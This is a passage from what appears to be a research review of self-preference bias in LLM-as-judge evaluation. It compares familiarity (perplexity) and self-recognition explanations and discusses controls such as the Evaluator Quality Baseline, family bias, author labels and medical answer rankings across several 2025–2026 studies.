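Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. They first measured self-preference against the human verdicts:

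bias = P(judge picks its own reply, if people preferred that reply) − P(judge picks the other reply, if people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. A faithful paraphrase would have kept GPT-4's disclaimer, so the replies would still have differed in this way.

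To test whether judges favour familiar text, the researchers computed the perplexity of both replies under each of six open models. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and, within each group, compared how often the judge chose a given reply with how often people did. The comparison with people matters because low-perplexity text may simply be clearer. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, all except the older models Dolly and StableLM.

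They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. For the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies, so authorship seemed to make no further difference. This is the main evidence that familiarity matters more than recognition.

The evidence has two important gaps. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. They added newer Llama models, whose verdicts also followed perplexity more closely than people's did. But Chatbot Arena contained no human verdicts on those models' own replies, so they could not make the crucial comparison between how the models and people judged those replies.

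One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation poorly. Its own replies were more familiar to it than other models' replies, and it favoured familiar text more than people did. It should therefore have favoured its own replies, but its self-preference score was slightly negative.

### What familiarity predicts for each edit

Let ℓ be the average log probability per token that the judge assigns to an answer. This is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so a higher ℓ means more familiar text. If familiarity drives the verdict, self-preference should grow with

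familiarity gap = ℓ(judge's own answer) − ℓ(competitor's answer)

An edit can narrow this gap by making the judge's answer less familiar or the competitor's answer more familiar.

| Edit | Expected effect on familiarity | Predicted self-preference | Measured self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing two words in the judge's answer | Judge's answer becomes less familiar | Falls | Fell in harmful cases |
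| Outside model restyles the judge's program | Judge's program becomes less familiar | Falls | Fell in eight of twelve pairings and rose in none |
| Outside model restyles both answers | Judge's answer loses more familiarity than the competitor's | Falls | DBG score fell for all four judges |
| Judge paraphrases the competitor's answer | Competitor's answer becomes more familiar | Falls | Rose |
| Judge and competitor exchange reasoning | Competitor's option gets the judge's wording, and the reverse | Falls | Fell for three larger judges, rose for two smaller ones |

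The self-recognition hypothesis makes the same predictions, because every edit should also make the judge's own answer harder to identify by its style. The successful edits therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither easily explains the results of judge paraphrasing.

Perplexity also depends on what an answer claims. In the lighthouse example, a judge that treats saving oil as Mara's motive will assign a higher probability to "oil" than to "smugglers", however the rest of the sentence is worded. Suppose each answer has 20 tokens, four of which state the main claim. The probabilities below are invented.

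| Answer | Probability of each of the four claim tokens | Probability of each of the other 16 tokens | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own ("to save oil") | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.424 |
| Competitor's, original ("to mislead the smugglers") | 0.01 | 0.5 | −1.476 |
| Competitor's, paraphrased by the judge | 0.01 | 0.7 | −1.206 |

Paraphrasing narrows the gap by only about a quarter, from 1.05 to 0.78, because most of the gap comes from the four tokens that state the claim. Shared belief and familiarity are therefore hard to separate. A judge that agrees with an answer will usually also assign it a higher probability, and rewording does not remove this part of the familiarity.

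This could explain why self-preference survives paraphrasing, but the gap in the example still narrows. Familiarity could explain the *increase* only if the paraphrase were less familiar to the judge than the competitor's original. That is possible, because a judge instructed to reword a text may produce a stilted sentence that it would rarely write when answering the question directly. Researchers could check this by computing each judge's perplexity on both versions. If the paraphrases were more familiar, familiarity could not have caused the increase, and lost detail would become a more likely cause.

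### Testing perplexity against recognition

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared the two explanations using the same judges. Each judge read one answer at a time and decided whether it met a specific criterion. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test, which the researchers could check by running the program.

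Self-preference was measured as the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures, divided by the average rate at which it wrongly passed failures by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge was 50% more likely to pass its own failures than those of models from other families.

For nine open models, the researchers sorted the answers into quarters by perplexity and compared the judge's own answers with others in the same quarter. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio between the two should be close to 1. Only the quarter with the lowest perplexity gave reliable results, because the judges' own answers rarely fell into the other three. In a separate analysis, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then split the judge's own answers by its reply.

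| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges still favoured their own programs over others in the same perplexity range, but only when they recognised the program as theirs. Pombal and colleagues take this as support for the self-recognition hypothesis. The other two benchmarks are less informative because most of these judges showed little self-preference on them to begin with.

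The LiveCodeBench result does not rule out familiarity. A quarter of all answers covers a wide range of perplexity, and the judge's own programs may be the most familiar in that quarter. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.48 is also wide, from 1.10 to 2.61.

The split by recognition has a different problem. If judges treated unrecognised programs as someone else's, the ratio for these programs should be about 1. It was 0.72, so the judges were considerably stricter with them than with other models' programs. This would make sense if judges claimed programs as their own because they looked correct, as they may have done in the restyling experiment.

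The effect of name labels is clearer evidence that familiarity isn't the only cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that familiarity can't explain why a score changes when the stated author changes but the text stays the same.

### Preference for models of the same family

A judge may also favour answers by related models, which it may find familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

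The researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would mostly measure how good Qwen's answers are. Scores calculated that way correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

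Awuni and colleagues then computed the log probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for the others. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so text from related models was much more predictable to the judges.

The researchers tested whether this accounted for the preference by fitting a statistical model that controlled for answer quality, style and length. Without token probabilities in the model, the coefficient for an answer from the judge's own family was 0.299, or about 35% higher odds of support. Adding token probabilities reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

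Familiarity therefore accounts for much of the association, but this does not mean that it causes 61% of the bias. In this kind of model, adding a variable can by itself change the other coefficients. A common cause could also make related text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues call the result descriptive and suggest an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

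The two-word edit comes close to that experiment. It probably made the judge's answer less predictable, and human raters detected no change in quality. But Mahbub and Feng would need the perplexity of each answer before and after the edit to test whether the answers whose perplexity rose most also lost the most support.

In the panel study, the measured family preference also depended heavily on how inconsistent verdicts were treated. The judges picked different winners in the two orders in 55.4% of cases, and Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties. When they used only the consistent verdicts, as Mahbub and Feng do, the average family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They don't regard the higher figure as a better estimate, because some judges were consistent far more often than others and so counted for more.

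### Answers in different languages

Comparing languages offers another test, since text in a language that a judge handles well should be more familiar to it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. The judges had written neither answer, since both came from a multiple-choice test that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, despite a prompt instructing them to ignore the language.

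The perplexity of these answers was hard to measure because an answer can have high perplexity just for being phrased differently from a model's usual replies. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each judge write its own answer to the question. They then used GPT-4.1 to insert the content of the test's answers into the judge's phrasing, and calculated perplexity only for the inserted part.

When M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, compared Chinese and English answers, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. The model also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

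Zhou and colleagues added the language of the answers as a variable in a regression that already included perplexity. This improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. A rewrite that made two answers equally predictable would therefore probably not remove all of a judge's preference between them. But the researchers warn that their procedure could not fully remove differences in phrasing, and this noise would make perplexity look less important than it is.

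## Testing judges on other models' wrong answers

Self-recognition and familiarity both explain why a judge would favour its own answers, but the size of the favouritism is uncertain. A judge that picks its own wrong answer has already failed to solve the question once. Roytburg and colleagues compare it to a student who could not solve an exam problem and is then shown two solutions. The student may guess or go by something superficial, and will sometimes pick the wrong solution no matter who wrote it.

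Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference persists mainly on questions where the judge performs badly. Either favouritism or poor grading could explain this. To tell the two apart, Roytburg and colleagues tested how often judges pick *other* models' wrong answers.

### The Evaluator Quality Baseline, step by step

In the earlier lighthouse question, the judge wrongly answered that Mara wants to save oil, and its competitor correctly answered that she wants to mislead smugglers. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers average the probability it gives to its own answer. Suppose the average is 0.60.

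They then look for other models that also got this question wrong. Each of these wrong answers takes the place of the judge's own, while the competitor's correct answer stays the same. Suppose two other models were wrong, and the judge gives their answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58. The average is 0.54, so the judge supported its own wrong answer by 0.06, or 6 points, more than the substitutes. Repeating this for every question the judge got wrong gives

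excess = average of [s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(other models' wrong answers)]

where s is the probability that the judge picks the wrong answer over the correct one. Roytburg and colleagues call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They divide the excess by its standard error and test whether it is greater than zero. Because they test in one direction only, a judge that clearly prefers the substitutes gets a p-value close to 1.

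The subtraction removes anything that affects both wrong answers equally, such as the difficulty of the question, a weak argument for the correct answer, or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the judge and the other model may both have been right, and the judge will probably support both answers. The control therefore measures how much of the raw rate is unrelated to the author, but difficulty may not account for all of that portion.

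### The reading questions again

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to three of the five judges that Mahbub and Feng had tested on QuALITY. In the table, the rates for other models' answers are the difference between the other two columns.

| Judge | Comparisons | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 2,146 | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
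| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,259 | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,341 | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |

The raw rates are within about 5 points of each other, so they hardly distinguish the judges. With the control, only Llama-4-Scout favours its own wrong answers. The two small judges are less likely to pick a wrong answer when they wrote it. This agrees with what Mahbub and Feng found for these three models.

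All three raw rates are also below 50%, which means the judges usually preferred the correct answer. These rates are average probabilities that include inconsistent verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with Mahbub and Feng's rates.

The results for each competitor show why a raw rate is hard to interpret. Each pair of figures below gives how often the judge picked its own wrong answer, then the excess in points.

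| Competitor with the correct answer | Llama-4-Scout as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.0%, +6.0 | 28.2%, −6.2 | 32.7%, −7.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 25.4%, +6.8 | 26.6%, −3.7 | 32.1%, −5.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | – | 21.2%, −2.5 | 29.6%, −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7%, +8.0 | 47.8%, −15.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9%, +5.8 | – | 40.7%, −12.9 |

Llama-4-Scout picked its own wrong answer about twice as often when the correct answer came from a small model, probably because small models defend a correct option less convincingly. Its excess over the control stayed between 5.8 and 8.0 points, so the control removed most of the competitor's effect.

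For the small judges, the excess was most negative when the competitor was the other small model. If the substitutes came from the same pool of five models, only the three large models could supply them there. Large models probably argue better, even for a wrong option. Against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B picked the substitutes' wrong answers 63.0% of the time and its own 47.8% of the time. Part of the negative excess may therefore reflect the small judges' weaker arguments, which could hide a slight preference for their own text.

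Weak substitutes could also inflate Llama-4-Scout's excess, because small models make more mistakes and so supply more of the wrong answers. But when a small model was the competitor, two of the three models that could supply substitutes were large, and the excess was still 5.8 or 8.0 points.

### What remains across all the experiments

Roytburg and colleagues also re-ran experiments from Chen and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface*, the paper that introduced the DBG score. They conclude from all 37,448 comparisons that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control.

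The 10.4% figure is roughly the simple average of the shares that remained for each judge on each task, excluding the news summaries. Negative shares cancel positive ones, so the average doesn't show how much remained for any particular judge. On QuALITY, for example, Llama-4-Scout kept 18% of its raw rate, while the two small judges had shares of −22% and −23%. The average of the three is −9%, even though Llama-4-Scout has a clear excess.

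Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 had a statistically significant excess and 21 had an excess of zero or below. The excess was often largest in bigger models, as with the Qwen judges on MMLU's factual questions and AlpacaEval's everyday requests.

| Qwen2.5 judge | MMLU: picks its own wrong answer | MMLU: excess | AlpacaEval: picks its own worse answer | AlpacaEval: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
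| 0.5B | – | – | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | – | – | 48.7% | −0.2 |
| 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 52.8% | +10.3 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 60.0% | +12.9 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 67.6% | +17.1 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 | – | – |

On AlpacaEval, the smallest judge had the higher raw rate, but the 32B judge had the larger excess. The smallest judge, whose DBG score of 41.7 looked like extreme self-preference, picked its own worse answer about half the time. It did the same with other models' worse answers, so it was probably guessing. The 32B judge made far fewer mistakes, but it picked its own worse answers more than twice as often as other models' worse answers (22.3% against 10.4%).

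On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 23.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B had −12.6. Roytburg and colleagues had not expected such a strong effect on questions with objective answers. They suggest that the models may have learned in training to favor certain ways of persuading, which then influence their verdicts. On mathematics, seven of the eleven judges had a negative excess. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20.0 points, but it got only 20 problems wrong.

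The result for news summaries was the most surprising, because they were the original evidence for the self-recognition hypothesis. GPT-4 picked its own summary about half the time when it was the worse one, but it picked other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5's results were similar. However, the summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all released after GPT-4. These summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same reference.

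### How well the wrong answers match

The control depends on the substitute being as good as the judge's answer. Roytburg and colleagues match the two only by outcome, requiring both to be wrong or both to be worse than the competitor's answer. On open-ended requests, the two can still differ greatly in quality. A strong judge's answer may be only slightly worse than the competitor's while the substitute is much worse, so even an unbiased judge would pick its own answer more often than it picks the substitute. This difference would grow with the size of the judge, as it does among the Qwen models on AlpacaEval.

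To check the matching, the researchers compared each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes. The correlation was 0.85, and the two rates were usually close. Using more substitutes per question did not change the results. But models with similar win rates can still differ in the quality of their losing answers.

Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways. If the judge answered that Mara wants to save oil and the substitute answer is that she is obeying her brother, the judge may prefer "to save oil" because it agrees with that answer. The control would count this effect of shared belief as part of the excess, so Llama-4-Scout's 6.5 points could come from agreement with the options it had picked. Agreement should have raised the excess for the two small judges too, but their excess was still negative.

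Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the explanation differed. They also ran a check using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Both results are averages over mathematics, programs and factual questions. The table shows five of the eleven judges, with the excess in points and its standard error in brackets.

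| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.1) | −3.8 (1.5) |

For the three largest judges in the table, a clear excess remained even when both wrong answers were the same. Agreement with the final answer can't explain this, so something in the judge's own wording or reasoning must have caused it. This is the paper's best evidence of favouritism beyond shared belief. However, with the two closest models as substitutes, only Qwen2.5-72B's excess was about two standard errors above zero.

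The choice of substitutes also changed the sign of the excess for four of the eleven judges. These averages don't exactly match the main results either. Gemma-2-27B has an excess of −6.8 here with all substitutes, but in the main results its excess is +1.4 on mathematics, +0.9 on factual questions and +8.4 on programs. The standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty in the results for individual judges.

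The researchers did not repeat the check with identical wrong answers on QuALITY. The significance test on QuALITY also somewhat overstates the significance of the results, because it treats all comparisons as independent. Each judge has more comparisons than there are questions in the set (2,086), so the same wrong answer must appear against several competitors.

### Related models and labels from other models

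Substitute answers from the judge's own model family could hide self-preference. Suppose a judge gives 6 extra points to its own answers and 4 to those of related models. If a related model supplies the substitute, the test would measure a self-preference of only 2 points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four families favoured related models, and an earlier analysis with human ratings found the same in some stronger judges.

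For that analysis, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one. The nine models then scored the same answers. Leaving out terms for the quality being rated and for random error, the statistical model is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

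Here β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is its bias towards its own answers, and λ is its bias towards answers from its model family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score the judge's answer and an unrelated model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

This method accounts for how good each answer is, so it can distinguish a narrow loss from a bad one, which matching by outcome cannot do. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, which resembles the negative excess of the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY. The correction for quality is imperfect because errors in the human scores leave some of the real difference between models in the bias terms.

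When Roytburg and colleagues excluded substitutes from the judge's family, the average excess across their experiments rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so including related models lowered measured self-preference only slightly on average. The effect could still be larger for an individual judge. Llama-4-Scout's substitutes could have come from two other Llama models, so its excess of 6.5 points may be slightly too low.

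Another weakness is that, on tasks without an answer key, other models decide which answers are worse. For AlpacaEval, truthfulness and translation, the three reference judges from *Beyond the Surface* decided by majority. Roytburg and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.68 for each pair of judges, and between 0.77 and 0.84 for each judge against the majority. The second range is higher partly because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority.

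The three models may also share a bias toward certain styles, so their agreement doesn't make the labels correct. For the news summaries, the labels came from GPT-5.2 alone, which is made by the same company as both judges. The researchers acknowledge that model-made labels can be biased and recommend using human ones. The QuALITY and MMLU results don't have this problem because people wrote the answer keys.

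### Consequences for the two-word edit

A judge with no excess picks its own wrong answers no more often than anyone else's, so hiding who wrote them should make little difference. If its accuracy improves after editing, the improvement needs another explanation. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained more overall accuracy from the two-word edit than any other judge but had an excess of −7.6 on the same questions. This makes it more likely that the edit moved its votes towards competitors that were usually right.

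For Llama-4-Scout, hiding authorship could remove, at most, roughly the 6.5-point excess, which would reduce its support for its own wrong answers from 35.3% to 28.8%. Hiding authorship can't correct the remaining mistakes, which Llama-4-Scout also makes with other models' wrong answers.

The control does not test the other two judges with harmful self-preference, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick. They appear in the new experiment only as competitors, and they are also the judges whose overall accuracy fell most after the edit. Roytburg and colleagues report results only for the original answers, so they do not show how editing or paraphrasing changes any judge's excess.

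The small judges showed no excess, although in the earlier third-party control every judge reacted more to edits of its own answers than to edits of other models' answers. Both results can be correct, because the third-party control did not match cases by whether the judge could solve the question. In a harmful case the judge had always answered wrongly, whereas a third-party judge may have answered correctly and be harder to sway.

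Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.4, whoever wrote it.

| Judge's view of the wrong answer | Picks it before the edit | Picks it after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, because it could not solve the question | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Fairly sure it is wrong, because it solved the question | 10% | 7% | −3 points |

If all self-evaluations were like the first row and half of the third-party comparisons were like the second, edits would shift the judge's results by 10 points for its own answers and 6.5 points for others' answers. The judge would look more sensitive to edits of its own text even though authorship played no part. Mahbub and Feng could test this by restricting the third-party comparisons to questions that the judge also got wrong.

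The two results are also compatible if a judge slightly prefers its own wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, familiar wording might add 4 points of support to the model's own wrong answers while its weaker arguments subtract 12, giving an excess of −8. An edit that halved the benefit of familiar wording would then reduce the model's mistakes by 2 points. The lack of an excess makes hidden authorship a less likely explanation for the edit's effect, but doesn't rule it out.

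Researchers would need to measure the excess before and after the edit, because the raw rate can move in the opposite direction from the excess. Chen and colleagues reported that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason step by step before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and got mixed results.

| Judge and task | Own wrong answer: direct verdict | Own wrong answer: after reasoning | Excess: direct verdict | Excess: after reasoning |
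|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.7% | 46.6% | +9.4 | +18.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 68.2% | +23.3 | +9.7 |

Reasoning slightly helped Qwen and slightly harmed Llama by the raw rate, but it doubled Qwen's favouritism and more than halved Llama's when measured by the excess. The tests with reasoning covered more wrong answers (148 instead of 29 for Qwen, and 591 instead of 58 for Llama), so some of the change may come from the different cases.

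For the two-word edit, the same idea requires editing the substitutes as well:

effect specific to authorship = (drop in support for the judge's own wrong answer) − (drop in support for the substitute)

Suppose support for the judge's own answer falls from 34% to 29%. If support for the substitute falls from 41% to 36%, both drops are 5 points, and the edit weakens an answer regardless of who wrote it. If support for the substitute falls only from 41% to 40%, 4 of the 5 points lost by the judge's own answer depend on who wrote it. The published results for Llama-3.1-8B are compatible with either outcome.

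## Newer judges on style-free choices and unlabelled medical answers

Most of the rewriting experiments used judges from 2024 and early 2025. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models in settings relevant to rewriting. In one, the judges scored choices that contained no model-written text. In the other, they ranked medical answers that had no names attached but kept their original wording.

### Story selections without a writing style

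In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST gave ten models a fixed list of 200 story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for one story, and repeated this 30 times. No model wrote a story, so all 300 selections are different combinations of the same 200 sentences.

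The choices still contained evidence of which model had made them. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints, compared with about seven for Claude Opus 4.7 and fewer than three for Mistral Large 3. Random selections would share two. A simple classifier that looked up the five most similar selections identified the correct model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It recognized all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 but only three of the 30 by Mistral Large 3.

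The same ten models then judged all 300 selections, with no labels showing who had made them. Each judge scored every selection three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. The table shows the averages over the four criteria.

| Judge | Own selections | Other models' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
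| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Five of these gaps are statistically significant. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own selections higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored theirs lower. Some of the high scores were probably deserved, since nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections among the best.

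### How two judges produced an apparent bias

To separate bias from quality, the researchers fitted a statistical model. Leaving out random error, it is

score = overall average + β (if the judge made the selection) + judge's leniency + quality of that model's selections + quality of this selection

The small apparent self-preference across all ten judges depended on Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. β was +0.181 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23) with these two judges and +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) without them. They barely distinguished between selections, and on every criterion at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring values.

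Two judges with raw gaps of only +0.04 and −0.08 could account for the whole effect because the other eight judges gave these two models' selections lower scores. The published averages imply that the difference was about one point compared with the other models' selections. The two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, did not mark their own selections down because they marked almost nothing down. The statistical model counts this missing deduction as self-preference. Judges that guess can inflate the DBG score for a similar reason.

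An average near zero can still hide biases in individual judges. When the researchers kept all ten judges but let β differ between them, the average effect was no longer significant (−0.08 to 0.44), and the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others do the opposite. The experiment does rule out a sizeable average preference for their own selections, at least among the eight judges that could tell selections apart.

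### Agreement without preference

This result is hard to reconcile with shared belief, Mahbub and Feng's explanation for why self-preference survives paraphrasing. A judge that has picked 20 constraints as the most useful should agree with that selection when it sees it again, yet the eight judges did not, on average, favor their own selections. The selections did reflect stable preferences, since otherwise the classifier could not so often have identified which model made them.

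One reason may be that the judges' preferences were weak. Claude Opus 4.7 replaced about 13 of its 20 constraints from one run to the next, so it can hardly have had a strong preference for any particular selection. A reading question has one correct option, so a judge's preference among the answers is probably stronger.

The models also picked constraints for their usefulness but scored them on four separate criteria, and a useful constraint need not be original. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 2.28 points higher than others for coherence but 1.04 points lower for originality. Shared belief could therefore matter a great deal for questions with a definite answer and very little for open-ended choices.

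The researchers also treat the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This is a weak test of familiarity as measured by perplexity, since every selection used sentences from the same list, in shuffled order, and the wording was therefore no more typical of one model than of another.

### Telling the judge that a selection is its own

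In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had made each selection, but half of the time this was false. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge had scored the two selections in each pair almost equally in the first experiment. It now scored each selection on its own, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's. The labels didn't name the other model, so its reputation could not affect the scores.

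| Who made the selection | Score when labelled as the judge's own | Score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored selections 0.30 points higher when they were labelled as its own and 0.34 points lower when they were labelled as not its own. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as not its own.

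The true author had almost no effect on the score, but this is not further evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier scores, which removes any preference the judge had already shown. The study did find that a judge's belief about authorship can change its score even when the content stays the same.

A judge that recognises its own style might respond as it would to such a label, and hiding the style would then help. But a judge reading unlabelled text has to infer the author from weak clues instead of being told, so the 0.43 points are a poor guide to how much its own style would affect its scores.

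The researchers repeated the label test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models, which Claude Haiku 4.5 first rewrote in a uniform style. Even after this restyling, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The judges did not score the original proposals, so it is unclear from this test whether restyling reduced any bias present without a label.

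### Medical answers with their wording intact

In the medical study, the judges did favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search platform. This collection, Real-POCQi, covers 30 specialties.

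The same eight models then acted as judges. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers in random order and without names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst. The prompt told judges not to infer which model had written an answer.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer:

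Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

Answer Rank Bias compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give that answer. If the other judges place it fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2 positions. A model that writes excellent answers is therefore not scored as biased for ranking them highly if the other judges do too. The Evaluator Quality Baseline instead keeps the same judge and replaces its wrong answer with another model's.

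All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the published win rates and average ranks.

| Judge | Average rank it gives its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
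| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The size of the bias is not fully comparable between judges. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed one position, and it nearly reached that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had room for a much larger bias. A simple win rate can also hide this bias, as the Qwen models show. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but still ranked it slightly higher than the other judges did.

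### Related models, missing criteria and visible names

Ansari and colleagues also compared whole model families and found that judges ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers conclude that it can't show whether models favour their family's answers or just their own.

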